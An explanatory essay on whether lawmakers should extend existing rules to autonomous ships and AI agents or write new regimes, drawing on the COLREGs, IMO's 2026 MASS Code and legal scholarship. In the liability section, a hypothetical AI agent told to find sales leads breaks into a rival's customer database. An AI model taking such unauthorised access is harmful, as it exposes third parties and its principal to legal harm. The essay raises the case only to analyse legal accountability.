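# Extending Existing Rulebooks to AI Agents or Writing New Regimes

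## What does it mean to extend a rulebook, and what counts as a new regime?

Most law about conduct assumes that a person is acting. The rules of the sea, the air, the road and the stock exchange developed when sailors, pilots, drivers and brokers did the work, and many of the duties in them refer to human senses, judgment or licenses. Now some ships steer themselves, drones fly with nobody aboard, some cars drive themselves, algorithms trade and, most recently, AI agents buy goods, send messages and run code for their users. Lawmakers can extend the existing rulebook to cover these machines by reinterpreting it, accepting equivalent ways to comply, amending it or adding an annex. Or they can write a new regime with its own categories, duties and approvals. The choice matters most during the transition, when humans and machines act side by side under the same authority.

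Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on board crosses a fishing ground and closes on a small boat hauling its nets. This case is close to a real one. The Japanese cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 carries a system that can navigate without a crew. Japan's transport ministry certified the system with effect from February 9, 2026, after demonstration voyages through waters that fishing boats use heavily and where fog is possible, according to *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026), a release from the Nippon Foundation, the charity behind the project. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* reported that the ship was chosen partly because of the fishing traffic and the fog.

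The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs) require a ship under power to keep out of the way of a vessel engaged in fishing (Rule 18, as reproduced in the US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*). The ship must take "early and substantial action to keep well clear", and any change of course should be large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar. The fishing boat must hold its course and speed. Its skipper may maneuver once it becomes apparent that the ship is not giving way, and must do so when the ship can no longer avert a collision alone. These are conduct rules, which govern how vessels behave in an encounter.

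The COLREGs' priority rules depend on details that a sailor takes in at a glance. Only gear that restricts maneuvering counts as fishing, so a boat towing trolling lines has no special priority. The priority also holds only between vessels in sight of one another. In fog, a different rule requires every vessel to slow to a safe speed, and one that detects another by radar alone must work out whether a collision threatens. The COLREGs define "in sight" as visual observation of one vessel from the other, and nobody drafting them in 1972 had reason to settle whether a camera feeding a computer counts as visual observation.

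An approval rule sets out what an operator must show before a machine may operate. For a crewed ship, much of the assurance comes from the officers' training and certificates, which software does not have. Japan's ministry therefore set up an advisory committee on autonomous ships in June 2024 to develop safety standards and inspection methods, and the committee published its findings a year later. The Nippon Foundation (2026) describes tests that must confirm that the sensors, collision-avoidance planners and other components work as they should. Four ships had passed the government's inspections by March 2026.

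If the two vessels still collide, a responsibility rule determines which person or company answers for it. Rule 2 of the COLREGs preserves the liability of the vessel and of its "owner, master, or crew" for neglecting the rules or any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen may require. The crewless ship has an owner but no crew, its master may be ashore, and Rule 2 does not mention the firm that wrote the route planner.

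Lawmakers can treat the three kinds of rule differently, for example by leaving the conduct rules unchanged, writing entirely new approval rules and amending the responsibility rules in a line or two. A question such as "should the old law cover autonomous ships?" can therefore have a different answer for each kind.

### From rereading to rewriting

The legal options can be ordered by how much of the old text they replace. The first is reinterpretation, which means reading an unchanged text so that it covers a machine. The COLREGs define a vessel as every description of watercraft capable of serving as transportation on water. The definition doesn't mention people on board, so it easily covers a crewless ship. The duty to keep a look-out "by sight and hearing" requires a broader reading, in which cameras and microphones count. Similarly, the US E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts formed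 with the help of an "electronic agent", and the law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the Act's definition of that term seems broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Reinterpretation takes no legislative time, but nobody can be sure of the reading until a court or a regulator has adopted it.

Equivalence is permission to meet a rule's purpose by means other than those the rule prescribes. Under Rule 1(e) of the COLREGs, for example, a government can accept the "closest possible compliance" from a vessel of special construction that it finds cannot carry the standard lights or sound signals. The provision covers only lights, shapes and signaling gear, so a government could not use it to excuse a ship from keeping a look-out. With an exemption, by contrast, the authority lifts the requirement and may or may not ask for something in its place.

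Amendment changes a rulebook's text. An amendment to the COLREGs, for example, covers wing-in-ground craft, machines that skim just above the surface of the sea. In flight they must keep well clear of all other vessels, and on the water they follow the same rules as any power-driven vessel. A common kind of amendment for machines is the deeming clause, which treats a requirement written for humans as met when a machine satisfies stated conditions. The parties to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic adopted one for the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver.

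A supplementary code goes further because it is a new instrument for machines, but it leaves the old rulebook in force. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted one for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. Under that code, a human master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

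At the top is the purpose-built regime, a law written for machines, with its own categories, duties and approvals. The best-known case, the European Union's AI Act, has its own definition of an AI system, its own risk tiers, and assessments that some systems must pass before they reach the market.

A rough way to tell the top two rungs apart is to imagine the old rulebook gone. A supplementary code would have many gaps, because it relies on the older rules for everything it leaves out, while a purpose-built regime would still mostly work.

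Few real cases are purely an extension or purely a new regime. The drafters of the EU's AI Act modeled its assessments on existing EU product safety law, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*. The Act also overlaps with other rules. A robot that uses AI can fall under both the Act and the EU's machinery rules, which *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes as a confusing and tangled overlap. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before AI agents came into wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that a framework designed for conventional AI systems can suit agents badly. A regime written for one generation of machines can therefore become the old rulebook for the next, and lawmakers must again choose between extending it and writing a new one.

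### AI agents and mixed populations

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as buying, sending, booking or running code, with limited human supervision. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an AI agent. Older automation also acted without step-by-step control, but it followed a path a programmer fixed in advance. An AI agent uses a model trained on data to work out its plan as it goes, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this makes its behavior harder to predict.

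The word "agent" can cause confusion because it has several meanings. In the law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and long-established rules determine when the agent's acts bind the principal and who pays when the agent does something wrong. The technical definition doesn't make the software a legal person or give it an identity that a court could pursue. The shipping code uses the word more loosely still, for any human or computer system that performs or supervises control actions. Software agents also differ from physical machines in the kinds of mistakes they make. An autonomous ship can strike a fishing boat, while an AI agent works through accounts, payments and messages, and most of its mistakes occur there.

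Anthropic ran a small experiment that shows an agent at work. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the company gave its AI model Claude an office vending machine to run, asking it to find out what employees wanted, set the prices, manage the stock and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for specialty drinks that people had asked for, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and granted steep discounts when employees asked for them. By the end of the month, the business had lost money.

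A mixed population is a group of humans and machines acting in the same space at the same time, under rules that must work for both. The little shop had one, and so does the fishing ground once the crewless ship enters it. Legacy participants are the people and equipment that were there before the machines arrived, such as the fishing boat.

### Why the middle is harder than either end

Human crews do not always follow the COLREGs. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of these rules were the largest contributing factor. But sailors share training and habits, and they have some sense of how other sailors break the rules.

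Collisions might be rarer still if machines steered every vessel, to judge by a simulation. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) presents a computer model of a ship that avoids others according to the traffic rules. When the model steered every vessel in 2,000 dangerous crossing situations, no vessel collided and about 98% reached their goal. In another 2,000 situations, vessels steered by the model faced one other vessel that it did not control. Between 3% and 4% of these situations ended in a collision, and the collisions happened when the other vessel did not react as the traffic rules require. The comparison is imperfect, because the two sets of situations differ and no human sailor took part. But it shows that a machine can follow the rules and still collide if the other party breaks them, and the 513 real collisions suggest that other parties often do.

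Part of the trouble is that expectations differ. The COLREGs give no number for terms such as "safe distance." Two experienced officers will mean roughly the same thing by the phrase, but a navigation system needs a figure or formula, and a fishing skipper cannot know which one its programmers chose. Expectations can also change as people learn how an agent behaves. The office employees soon found that the shopkeeper gave discounts on request. Similarly, a skipper who learns that crewless ships always turn away early might begin to cut across their bows, a risk no sensible person would take with a tired officer on the bridge.

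Equipment differs too. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). The size thresholds for carrying it, restated in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), cover ships of 300 gross tons and upward on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 tons and upward on other voyages, and all passenger ships. A small fishing boat falls below these thresholds, although national law may be stricter. The crewless ship must therefore find the boat by radar and camera, even though a transmitter would help it most with boats like this.

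The newcomers' share of traffic also keeps changing, a problem neither end state has. While there are only a handful of autonomous ships, hardly any skipper will have met one, and it would be odd to retrain every fishing crew for them. If a third of the traffic were autonomous, the same retraining might be well worth doing. A rule that machines always give way to humans causes few problems when machines are rare. But it doesn't settle what happens when two machines meet, and in a crowded channel it could leave much of the traffic waiting for the rest.

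### Five tests for a rule in transition

Five questions separate rules that cope with a mixed population from rules that do not.

1. Can each party predict the other at the moment of encounter? This has to hold in both directions, for the skipper looking at the ship and for the system tracking the boat.
2. Is someone answerable for the machine, that is, a person or company whom the injured party can find and who cannot point to the software instead?
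3. Does the rule cover hazards peculiar to machines? A crewless ship can lose its link to shore or suffer a cyberattack. One remote operator may be supervising several ships over a delayed connection, and a faulty software update could reach a whole fleet on the same day.
4. What burden falls on legacy participants? They may have to buy equipment, learn new signals or give up water they used to work in, for the benefit of somebody else's machine.
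5. Can lawmakers revise the rule as evidence comes in? Early rules rest on guesses about how the machines will behave, and some of the guesses will be wrong.

A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another. Rule 18 of the COLREGs, applied unchanged to the crewless ship, scores best on burden because the fishing skipper buys nothing, learns nothing new and keeps the old priority. The rule does fairly well on prediction, since both sides can know who must give way, although not at what distance. It fails on machine hazards because it doesn't cover a lost satellite link.

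Suppose a government told crewless ships to give way only to boats that broadcast their position. The ship's task would be far easier, and a skipper with a working transmitter would know that the ship had to give way to him. But fishing boats would have to carry transmitters to keep their priority, and a skipper whose transmitter had failed could lose his without knowing it.

Approval rules have the opposite strengths and weaknesses from Rule 18. A ministry can require tests for sensor failure, loss of communications and hostile intrusion, which would deal with most of the third question. But the resulting certificate would not help the skipper during an encounter, since he cannot see it and it would not show which way the ship was about to turn. A strict responsibility rule would make the owner pay for any collision, whatever its cause. This would settle who is answerable and might push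 owners toward better systems, but the skipper would be just as unsure of the ship's next move.

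## Why do some people want to extend old rules and others to write new ones?

Lawyers argued over the same choice for the internet in the 1990s, and people who disagree about AI agents still draw on both sides of that argument. Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that computer networks did not need their own body of law. The title comes from a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that it taught no course on "The Law of the Horse". Courts decide many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. But a student who read only those cases would learn little about contract or injury law, and Easterbrook thought that even a future horse trader would do better to study the general law.

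He also doubted that lawyers, himself included, knew enough to write good rules. He expected lawyers' beliefs about computers to be mostly false, and his own knowledge of networks to be out of date within five years. "The blind are not good trailblazers," he wrote. American courts still could not agree on when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, so he saw little chance of fitting rules to a technology that changed much faster. His first answer to what should be done was "By and large, nothing."

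Easterbrook wanted more new law than his slogan suggests. He asked lawmakers to make vague rights clearer and to create property rights where none existed. Web addresses, for instance, went to whoever claimed them first, and a satirist had taken one that looked like the home of President Clinton's re-election campaign. Easterbrook objected to specialized law, whether old or new, and some old rulebooks are specialized, such as the COLREGs, which cover only ship traffic. His reasoning favors applying general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, to a crewless ship, but it gives much less support to extending a specialized code to a machine its drafters never pictured.

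*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes a rule that stopped working online even though nobody had changed it. American laws restrict the sale of pornography to children. In a shop the restriction mostly works, because children can't easily hide their age from the seller. A website in the 1990s couldn't tell them apart from adults, because their requests looked the same. Privacy had a similar problem. A shopper would notice a store guard following her and writing down every item she looked at, and she could leave. A website can keep the same record without her knowledge.

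Lessig argued that law always works alongside social norms, prices and the physical makeup of a place, which also restrain people, so legislators can leave out whatever those already take care of. There are special laws against stealing cars and planes but none against stealing skyscrapers, because nobody can steal one. When software replaces the physical setting, it can remove a restraint that a rule depended on but didn't state.

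Lawmakers can then rewrite the rule or change the technology so that the old rule works again. Lessig described a browser setting that would tell websites only that the user was a child. He preferred it to a digital ID for adults, because an ID that also showed residence and citizenship would let governments control far more than pornography. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI regulation, raises the similar possibility of identification systems for AI agents that buy, sell or make phone calls.

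Like Easterbrook, Lessig wanted a new property right, in his case over personal data, so the two were closer than their exchange suggests. They differed on whether studying one medium closely teaches lawyers anything about the rest of the law. For any particular rule, part of that dispute is factual, because someone has to work out which unstated conditions the rule relied on and check whether they still hold.

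### Finding the real gap

Most new technology leaves no gap in the law. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the electric can opener as an example. When a new technology does cause legal problems, she finds four kinds. People may be able to do something so new that it needs its own rule. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. The rule may cover conduct it shouldn't, or miss conduct it should cover. Or the reason for the rule may no longer exist.

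Her railroad example shows how new technology can make a sound rule outdated. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that a railroad worker took on the risks of the job and could not make the company pay for an injury, partly because it thought workers were best placed to keep one another safe. Then engineers invented power brakes and automatic couplers, and safety came to depend mostly on what the companies bought. The companies were slow to buy the equipment. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress wrote a new rule requiring the equipment and amended the old one, so that railroads running without the equipment could no longer argue that workers had accepted the risk. The same question of who can prevent an accident comes up whenever a user hands a task to an AI agent that somebody else built.

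Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, separate three questions that people tend to confuse: whether an existing rule applies, whether it still serves its purpose, and who should decide. Their example is a self-driving car and the speed limit. If the limit exists because human drivers react slowly, it may be pointless for a car that reacts faster, but if it exists to save fuel, it is as useful as ever. Pedestrians are another reason to keep the limit when self-driving and human-driven cars share the road, since they rely on cars going at roughly the usual speed when they judge a gap in traffic. Each institution that might decide has a weakness. Courts can apply the limit but have no general power to make law, legislatures lack the technical expertise, and a road safety agency knows more about roads than about robotics.

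The legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014 because he thought robots and AI had unique features and gave people novel experiences, and in 2015 he argued that robotics is an exceptional technology. Crootof and Ard borrowed his idea of applying lessons from internet law to robots, but they reject his exceptionalism because they think new technologies raise familiar kinds of uncertainty. Judging the whole technology at once is also too coarse. In one of their examples, a self-driving truck might count as a vehicle under the speed limit and as a servant when a court decides whether the company must pay for an accident. This criticism weakens Calo's general claim more than his proposal for a commission, because a body that understood robots could be useful even if every rule it applied were old.

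### The pacing problem

Many calls for new law rest on the worry that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations, which *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, calls the pacing problem. The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, who wrote in 1981 that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and that by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is often too embedded to control easily.

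People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some want legislators to act early, before companies have settled on their designs. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislators should hold back, because the technology changes faster than they can update the rules, and they will be stuck with obsolete text.

The premise that law lags behind technology is also less general than it sounds. Crootof and Ard call it facile, pointing out that the inventor of a "thingamabob" must already obey commercial law when selling it and will have to pay for hitting somebody with it. Fairfield argues in *Runaway Technology* that law is often far ahead of technology. The length of any delay also depends on what has gone wrong. If a rule is merely unclear, one court decision or agency notice may be enough. If the assumption behind it no longer holds, as with the railroads, the wait can last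 until a legislature has the time and votes to change it.

### What extension has going for it

Old rules are better understood than new ones because courts have already applied them, and officials already enforce them. They also put the same duties on everyone, and nobody can escape a duty by relabeling a product. Dickinson makes this case for general law, arguing that courts have long experience with fraud and harm and can deal with chatbots as they dealt with earlier inventions. In his view, lawmakers who write special rules know too little, fall under the influence of the largest firms and then find the rules hard to update. He does not rule out legal change, but he wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

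A rule's known meaning is more useful when the new machine resembles the rule's original subject in the way that matters. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 put submarines under the rules for surface warships, which had to see a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. A submarine had no room to take them aboard and could not safely escort the ship to port. Everyone knew what the rule meant, but navies widely ignored it in the Second World War, although it still technically binds the parties. Crootof and Ard treat this as an analogy that failed. The example is imperfect because submarines had already sunk many merchant ships in the First World War, and some governments may have wanted a rule that submarines could hardly obey.

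Existing enforcers help only where one of them is clearly responsible. Britain dropped a plan for a new regulator of online harms and gave the task to Ofcom, its communications regulator. Ritchie and colleagues report that it is still unclear whether politically manipulative AI-generated content falls under Ofcom, the Electoral Commission or neither.

The loophole argument is strongest against purpose-built regimes, because they must define the machines they cover. Calo himself noted that robots have no single, uncontested definition, and the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley advised lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning they should regulate conduct rather than kinds of machine. But old law can also have a loophole when an offense depends on a person's state of mind.

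Measurements can't settle the argument for equal duties, because people who agree on every fact about a ship can still disagree about what standard its owner should meet. One person thinks it unfair for the owner to meet a looser standard than a fisherman does, while another thinks a machine with better night vision than any human should meet a stricter one.

### Where new law is hard to avoid

British law often bases liability on what people expected, knew or intended. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to find sales leads, and the agent breaks into a rival's customer database. The basic hacking offense in the Computer Misuse Act requires a person who meant to get in and knew that the access was unauthorized, and here there may be no such person. Ritchie and colleagues warn of an accountability loophole, though courts might close part of it by reinterpreting the law.

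Ritchie and colleagues think it would be better to establish general principles for how criminal liability works when AI agents are involved than to amend the Computer Misuse Act, the Fraud Act and dozens of other statutes one by one. Separate amendments could arrive in different years with different wording, so if an agent broke several laws, its owner could face several different tests. The British government's 2021 AI strategy, which relied mainly on existing regulators, listed inconsistent or contradictory approaches across sectors among the drawbacks of doing so. How serious the problem is depends on how many statutes have tests of mental state that are hard to apply to AI agents, which lawyers can check. General principles would be hard to draft, however, because Parliament has set different mental tests for different crimes, often on purpose, and a single formula could remove those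 differences.

This proposal falls somewhere between the two camps. It is new law, but it is general in the way Easterbrook liked and would leave the Fraud Act in force, so it is closer to a supplementary code than to a purpose-built regime. For discrimination, Ritchie and colleagues would instead update the existing framework to cover decisions by algorithms, without separate rules for AI. Where agents disrupt one sector of the economy, they think rules for that sector may fit better.

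The remaining argument for new law is about evidence. A court usually hears about a machine after an accident, from parties who may not know how it works. An approval rule can make the manufacturer test the machine beforehand and hand over the results. A system that keeps learning may change after it passes the test, however. Perlo and colleagues find current robot regulations ill-suited to systems that are highly autonomous and keep learning, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification for robots that use AI.

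Dickinson would reply that lawmakers cannot gather such detailed and fast-changing knowledge. This is a good objection to rules that dictate a design, but a weaker one to a duty to test and report, because the purpose of that duty is to find things out. His worry about large firms shaping the rules applies to both approaches, because the firms hold most of the evidence.

Lawmakers must also decide who should lose out while they wait for evidence, and that choice depends partly on values. Crootof and Ard point out that if lawmakers start with permissive rules, the people a technology harms have to campaign for a rule, whereas if they start with precautionary ones, those who profit from it have to campaign for a looser rule. Companies are often fewer and better organized than the people they might harm, so lawmakers will probably hear sooner about rules that are too strict than about rules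 that are too lax.

### Neutral words with human assumptions

Some drafters hope to avoid the dispute by writing rules that name no technology. US copyright law, for example, covers copying "by any method now known or later developed". Bennett Moses tried the idea on an imaginary car safety rule. A requirement for anti-lock brakes favors one device. A requirement to stop within a set distance on a wet road treats all brakes alike, but a car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit would fail. So she tried requiring a car to avoid any harmful collision with a stationary object that "becomes visible to a driver" at a set distance, but that would not cover flying cars. Only a duty to act so as to preserve human life would still work whatever was invented, and it would give a car maker almost no guidance.

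Although the visibility test doesn't specify a type of brake, it also assumes a human driver who can see, which is easier to notice now than in 2007. Crootof and Ard give a similar example from road safety law, where rules that require trucks to stop so the driver can sleep would also delay a truck with no driver. Signature requirements once assumed that people signed by hand with a pen, so lawmakers passed statutes on electronic signatures.

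Assumptions about human speed are the hardest to spot because they are often unwritten. A scammer who dials every number himself can cheat only so many people in a day. Ritchie and colleagues note that AI agents can already automate some scam calls, and that regulators could struggle to scale up enforcement to match. The same fraud law covers both manual and automated calls. Legal conduct can also cause problems. If agents moved their users to better deals whenever one appeared, consumers would gain, but some institutions depend on customers who rarely switch.

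Bennett Moses concluded that neutrality has to come from the whole legal system, because no single statute can guarantee it. Under her approach, a legislature sets a fairly broad goal, an expert agency writes and updates the detailed rules, and judges read the text in light of its purpose. This makes the rules easier to revise if the agency has the power and the will to act.

The choice between specific and general rules also affects who holds power. As Crootof and Ard explain, a specific rule keeps the decision with the lawmaker, while a general one passes it to the judges, officials and companies who interpret it. Facts can show how often a specific rule would need replacing, but not how much certainty is worth. A fishing skipper who needs to know tonight which boat gives way has good reason to want a specific rule, even one that will be out of date in five years, while a company that updates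 its navigation software every month has good reason to want a general one.

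## How did shipping make room for ships without crews?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) began with its existing treaties. From 2018 to 2021, its Maritime Safety Committee, where governments agree on the technical rules for merchant ships, reviewed those treaties provision by provision and noted where each provision depended on people on board. In this review, which IMO called the regulatory scoping exercise, the committee considered separately for each provision whether to extend it or write new law. It thereby avoided the mistake Crootof and Ard warn against, judging a whole technology at once.

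The reviewers distinguished four degrees of autonomy. A first-degree ship has automated processes, but seafarers on board are ready to take over. Second- and third-degree ships are controlled remotely, the second with seafarers on board and the third with nobody on board. On a fourth-degree ship, the operating system makes the decisions.

For each degree, they sorted the provisions into four classes. Class A provisions apply to autonomous ships and would prevent them from operating. Class B provisions apply and cause no difficulty. Class C provisions don't stop an autonomous ship, but they may need clarifying or amending, or may leave a gap. Class D provisions don't apply to such ships. A provision's class could change with the degree. For example, a crew member's duty to close a valve by hand is harmless on a first-degree ship, but nobody could perform it on a third-degree one. A rule about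 hull strength works the same way at every degree.

The reviewers then decided whether to rely on equivalence or an agreed interpretation, amend the treaty, or write a new instrument, or whether none of these was necessary.

The same obstacles to crewless ships turned up in several treaties. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, relies on manual controls, bridge alarms and crew members who fight fires. Under the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW), it is unclear whether an operator ashore is a seafarer. Rescue duties depend on someone being there to help survivors out of the water. Nobody had settled what "master", "crew" or "responsible person" means on a ship with no one aboard.

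Amending each treaty separately could have produced different answers to that last question. It could also have caused trouble for conventional ships, which would have had to follow provisions rewritten for a kind of ship that hardly existed. The committee therefore preferred a single instrument. In its summary of the exercise, IMO suggested a code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), with goals and functional requirements suitable for all four degrees of autonomy. Ritchie and colleagues have the same worry about amending British criminal statutes one by one for AI agents.

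The review sorted provisions one at a time and recommended new law, even though many of them needed no change. The obstacle was a few words shared across provisions, and it made sense to define them once.

### A code on top of the old treaties

The committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, as resolution MSC.595(111), and invited governments to apply it from July 1, 2026. The code is voluntary and mostly uses "should" rather than "shall", but the drafters wrote it so that IMO could later make it binding. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, and only where the government whose flag the ship flies considers compliance with the other instruments impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships or warships.

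The Code has three parts. Part I sets out its purpose, scope and definitions. Part II contains principles for every autonomous or remotely operated ship, including approval, risk assessment, software and staffing. Part III covers particular functions, such as navigation, connectivity and fire protection, and a government can waive chapters that a ship doesn't need. Several chapters of Part III first require compliance with the existing treaty and then add what is missing. For example, the fire chapter keeps the SOLAS objectives and adds that a fire in a compartment linked to the ship's controls should leave the ship under control or in a safe state planned beforehand.

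IMO attached the Code's rules to functions instead of the four degrees of autonomy, which do not appear among its definitions, so a ship may steer itself across open water, hand over to a remote operator near port and have people aboard to look after the engines. This fits real voyages better than a single label for the whole ship. It also means a ship with a crew can be a MASS if software has taken over some of the crew's work.

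Approval depends on a document called the concept of operations, which describes the ship, its systems and how people and software divide the work. The company uses this document to define an operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, including sea area, weather, radio coverage and traffic. For traffic, the Code's template suggests a limit such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designers have planned and tested. If it can't, contingency plans apply.

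The company and the flag government work through preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The company must also submit a list of every departure from the ordinary rules and explain why its own solution is as good. The process follows IMO's existing guidelines on alternatives and equivalents, and in effect makes equivalence a routine procedure. The resulting file resembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Simulation can supply part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests.

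The approval process continues after the ship enters service. A change to the concept of operations means repeating the affected part of the risk assessment, and a major software update can require a new survey. These rules partly answer the objection that a machine can change after it passes its test. They work less well for software that changes gradually, because an inspector needs an identifiable update to inspect.

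The responsibility rule is stricter than the technology requires. Every ship should have one human master at any given time, though several masters can take turns on one voyage. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. Otherwise, the master may work from a remote operations center, an approved site ashore from which people can run some or all of the ship's functions. A center needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and only one place should control a ship at a time. If attackers compromise the center, the ship should be able to cut contact with it and then either enter a fallback state or accept control from elsewhere.

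The Code's staffing chapter sets no maximum number of ships for one master or operator, leaving that to each flag government. Under the Code, adding a second ship to a center approved for one may mean reviewing the approval. The number matters because a master responsible for ten ships may know little about any of them when something goes wrong.

### One crossing, rule by rule

The Code created no new rules for encounters with other vessels. An autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs and has no privilege over conventional ships, so avoiding collisions depends on how well the 1972 rules work when nobody is on the bridge.

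Suppose a crewless cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) on a clear afternoon. A crewed coastal cargo ship is heading west at the same speed, approaching from the crewless ship's right. Each is four nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in 20 minutes if neither acts.

Rule 5 requires both vessels to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available ...". On the coaster, an officer sees the other ship and takes its compass bearing several times. If the bearing hardly changes while the distance shrinks, the ships are at risk of colliding. Radar and cameras can make the same measurement, probably more regularly than a tired officer does.

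A crewless ship satisfies the words "sight and hearing" only if they are read broadly enough to include cameras and microphones. On a strict reading, they mean human senses, which the "available means" supplement but do not replace. A remote operator watching live video comes closer to the strict reading, but she sees only what the connection transmits.

STCW requires the officer on watch to be physically on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. For people ashore, the Code has something close to a deeming clause, which lets a flag government consider a remote operations center to be such a place. According to IMO's report of the May session, one delegation thought there was too little experience with these centers to decide the point, and insisted that the wording should not change existing mandatory requirements. The second concern is reasonable, since a voluntary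 code cannot amend a binding convention.

Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid passing ahead of the other. In this case, that is the crewless ship. The rule is purely geometric, so software can apply it without reinterpretation.

Rules 16 and 8 require the crewless ship to take early and noticeable action to keep clear of the coaster, just as it would for a fishing boat, and to pass at a safe distance. Suppose the crewless ship turns to starboard 12 minutes before the collision would happen. If we ignore the time it takes to turn, a change of 10 degrees would take it about 0.3 nautical miles (550 meters) behind the coaster, and a change of 40 degrees would take it about 1.2 nautical miles behind. Both turns avoid a collision, but only the larger one is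 easy for the coaster's officer to recognize. If the ship waits until six minutes are left, the same 40-degree turn gives a gap of only about 0.6 nautical miles.

A machine can follow Rule 8 only after someone has chosen figures like these. An officer chooses them during each encounter, but programmers choose them months earlier for every encounter, and the flag government has to judge their choice when it approves the ship.

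If the crewless ship instead comes from the coaster's right, Rule 17 puts it in the fishing boat's position. It must hold its course and speed, but it may maneuver if the coaster fails to act, and must eventually do so. Software can estimate when that duty begins from the two ships' speeds and turning ability. But the permission begins only when the coaster's failure to act is "apparent", and a coaster whose officer is about to turn looks the same as one whose officer is asleep.

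Programming a crewless ship to act early, as a cautious programmer will want to do, can increase the danger. The officer on a nearby coaster may be planning to pass behind the crewless ship, expecting it to hold its speed. If it slows down, he may steer straight toward it. Rule 17 of the collision regulations can require a ship to hold its course and speed even while its own instruments show danger, but a company may find it hard to defend a machine that did so and then collided.

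Rule 2 of the collision regulations holds owners and crews to "the ordinary practice of seamen" and lets them depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Courts judge ordinary practice by what competent sailors do, such as calling the master early or posting an extra look-out near fishing boats. Autonomous navigation systems have no such practice yet. A court could ask whether an autonomous ship did at least as well as a competent crew would have, which would protect other ships nearby. If it instead compared the ship with other autonomous ships, the first companies to operate them would largely set their own standard.

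Records may make these questions easier to answer than they are for human crews. Under the Code, ships should keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct their automated decisions, store them for at least 30 days and make them available to accident investigators. After a collision, a judge could see when the software detected the coaster and what it decided, but could not tell from the logs who has to pay. IMO's Legal Committee has a separate road map for its work on autonomous ships, and at the May session one government stressed the importance of liability, possibly strict liability for the more autonomous ships.

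### Signals and radio calls

The COLREGs also require vessels to signal to one another. A ship that turns to starboard to avoid another in sight must sound one short blast on its whistle. If it is unclear whether the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision, it must sound at least five. A machine can easily sound these blasts, but hearing them is harder because microphones on a moving ship pick up wind and engine noise, and the software must work out which vessel made the sound.

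The problem matters less when ships are far apart. An annex to the COLREGs gives a range of about 1.5 nautical miles for the whistle of a medium-sized ship. In the crossing above, the ships are still 3.4 nautical miles apart when the crewless one turns, so a human crew would probably not hear the signal either. Sound matters more at close quarters and in fog, when ships must signal regularly and those without radar may have little other information about nearby ships.

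The signal for doubt causes a different difficulty because software needs a set threshold for uncertainty, whereas a person can go by feeling unsure. If the threshold is too low, the ship will sound the signal at every fishing boat nearby, and skippers will learn to ignore it.

Officers who are uncertain often call the other ship by radio, although the COLREGs don't require it. Modern software can recognize and produce speech, but the ships may agree to pass differently from how the rules would otherwise have them pass, and somebody must have the authority to make that agreement. The Code relies on people for this. The control station ashore should be able to communicate through the ship, and the SOLAS provisions on working language, including the use of English between bridges, extend to its staff. A call from a nearby ship could therefore reach a person, provided that the connection works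 and the operator isn't busy with another ship.

The COLREGs also leave unclear how to treat a crewless ship that loses its connection. They class a vessel that cannot maneuver because of some exceptional circumstance as "not under command". Such a vessel shows special lights or shapes, and most other vessels must keep out of its way. A crewless ship that stops in its fallback state after losing its link may or may not meet this definition, since its engines and rudder may still work perfectly. If it does, a failure on the company's side shifts the duty to give way onto other vessels. The rule that autonomous ships have no privilege counts against a generous reading, but it does not help a skipper predict what the drifting ship will do.

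### How autonomous is an autonomous ship?

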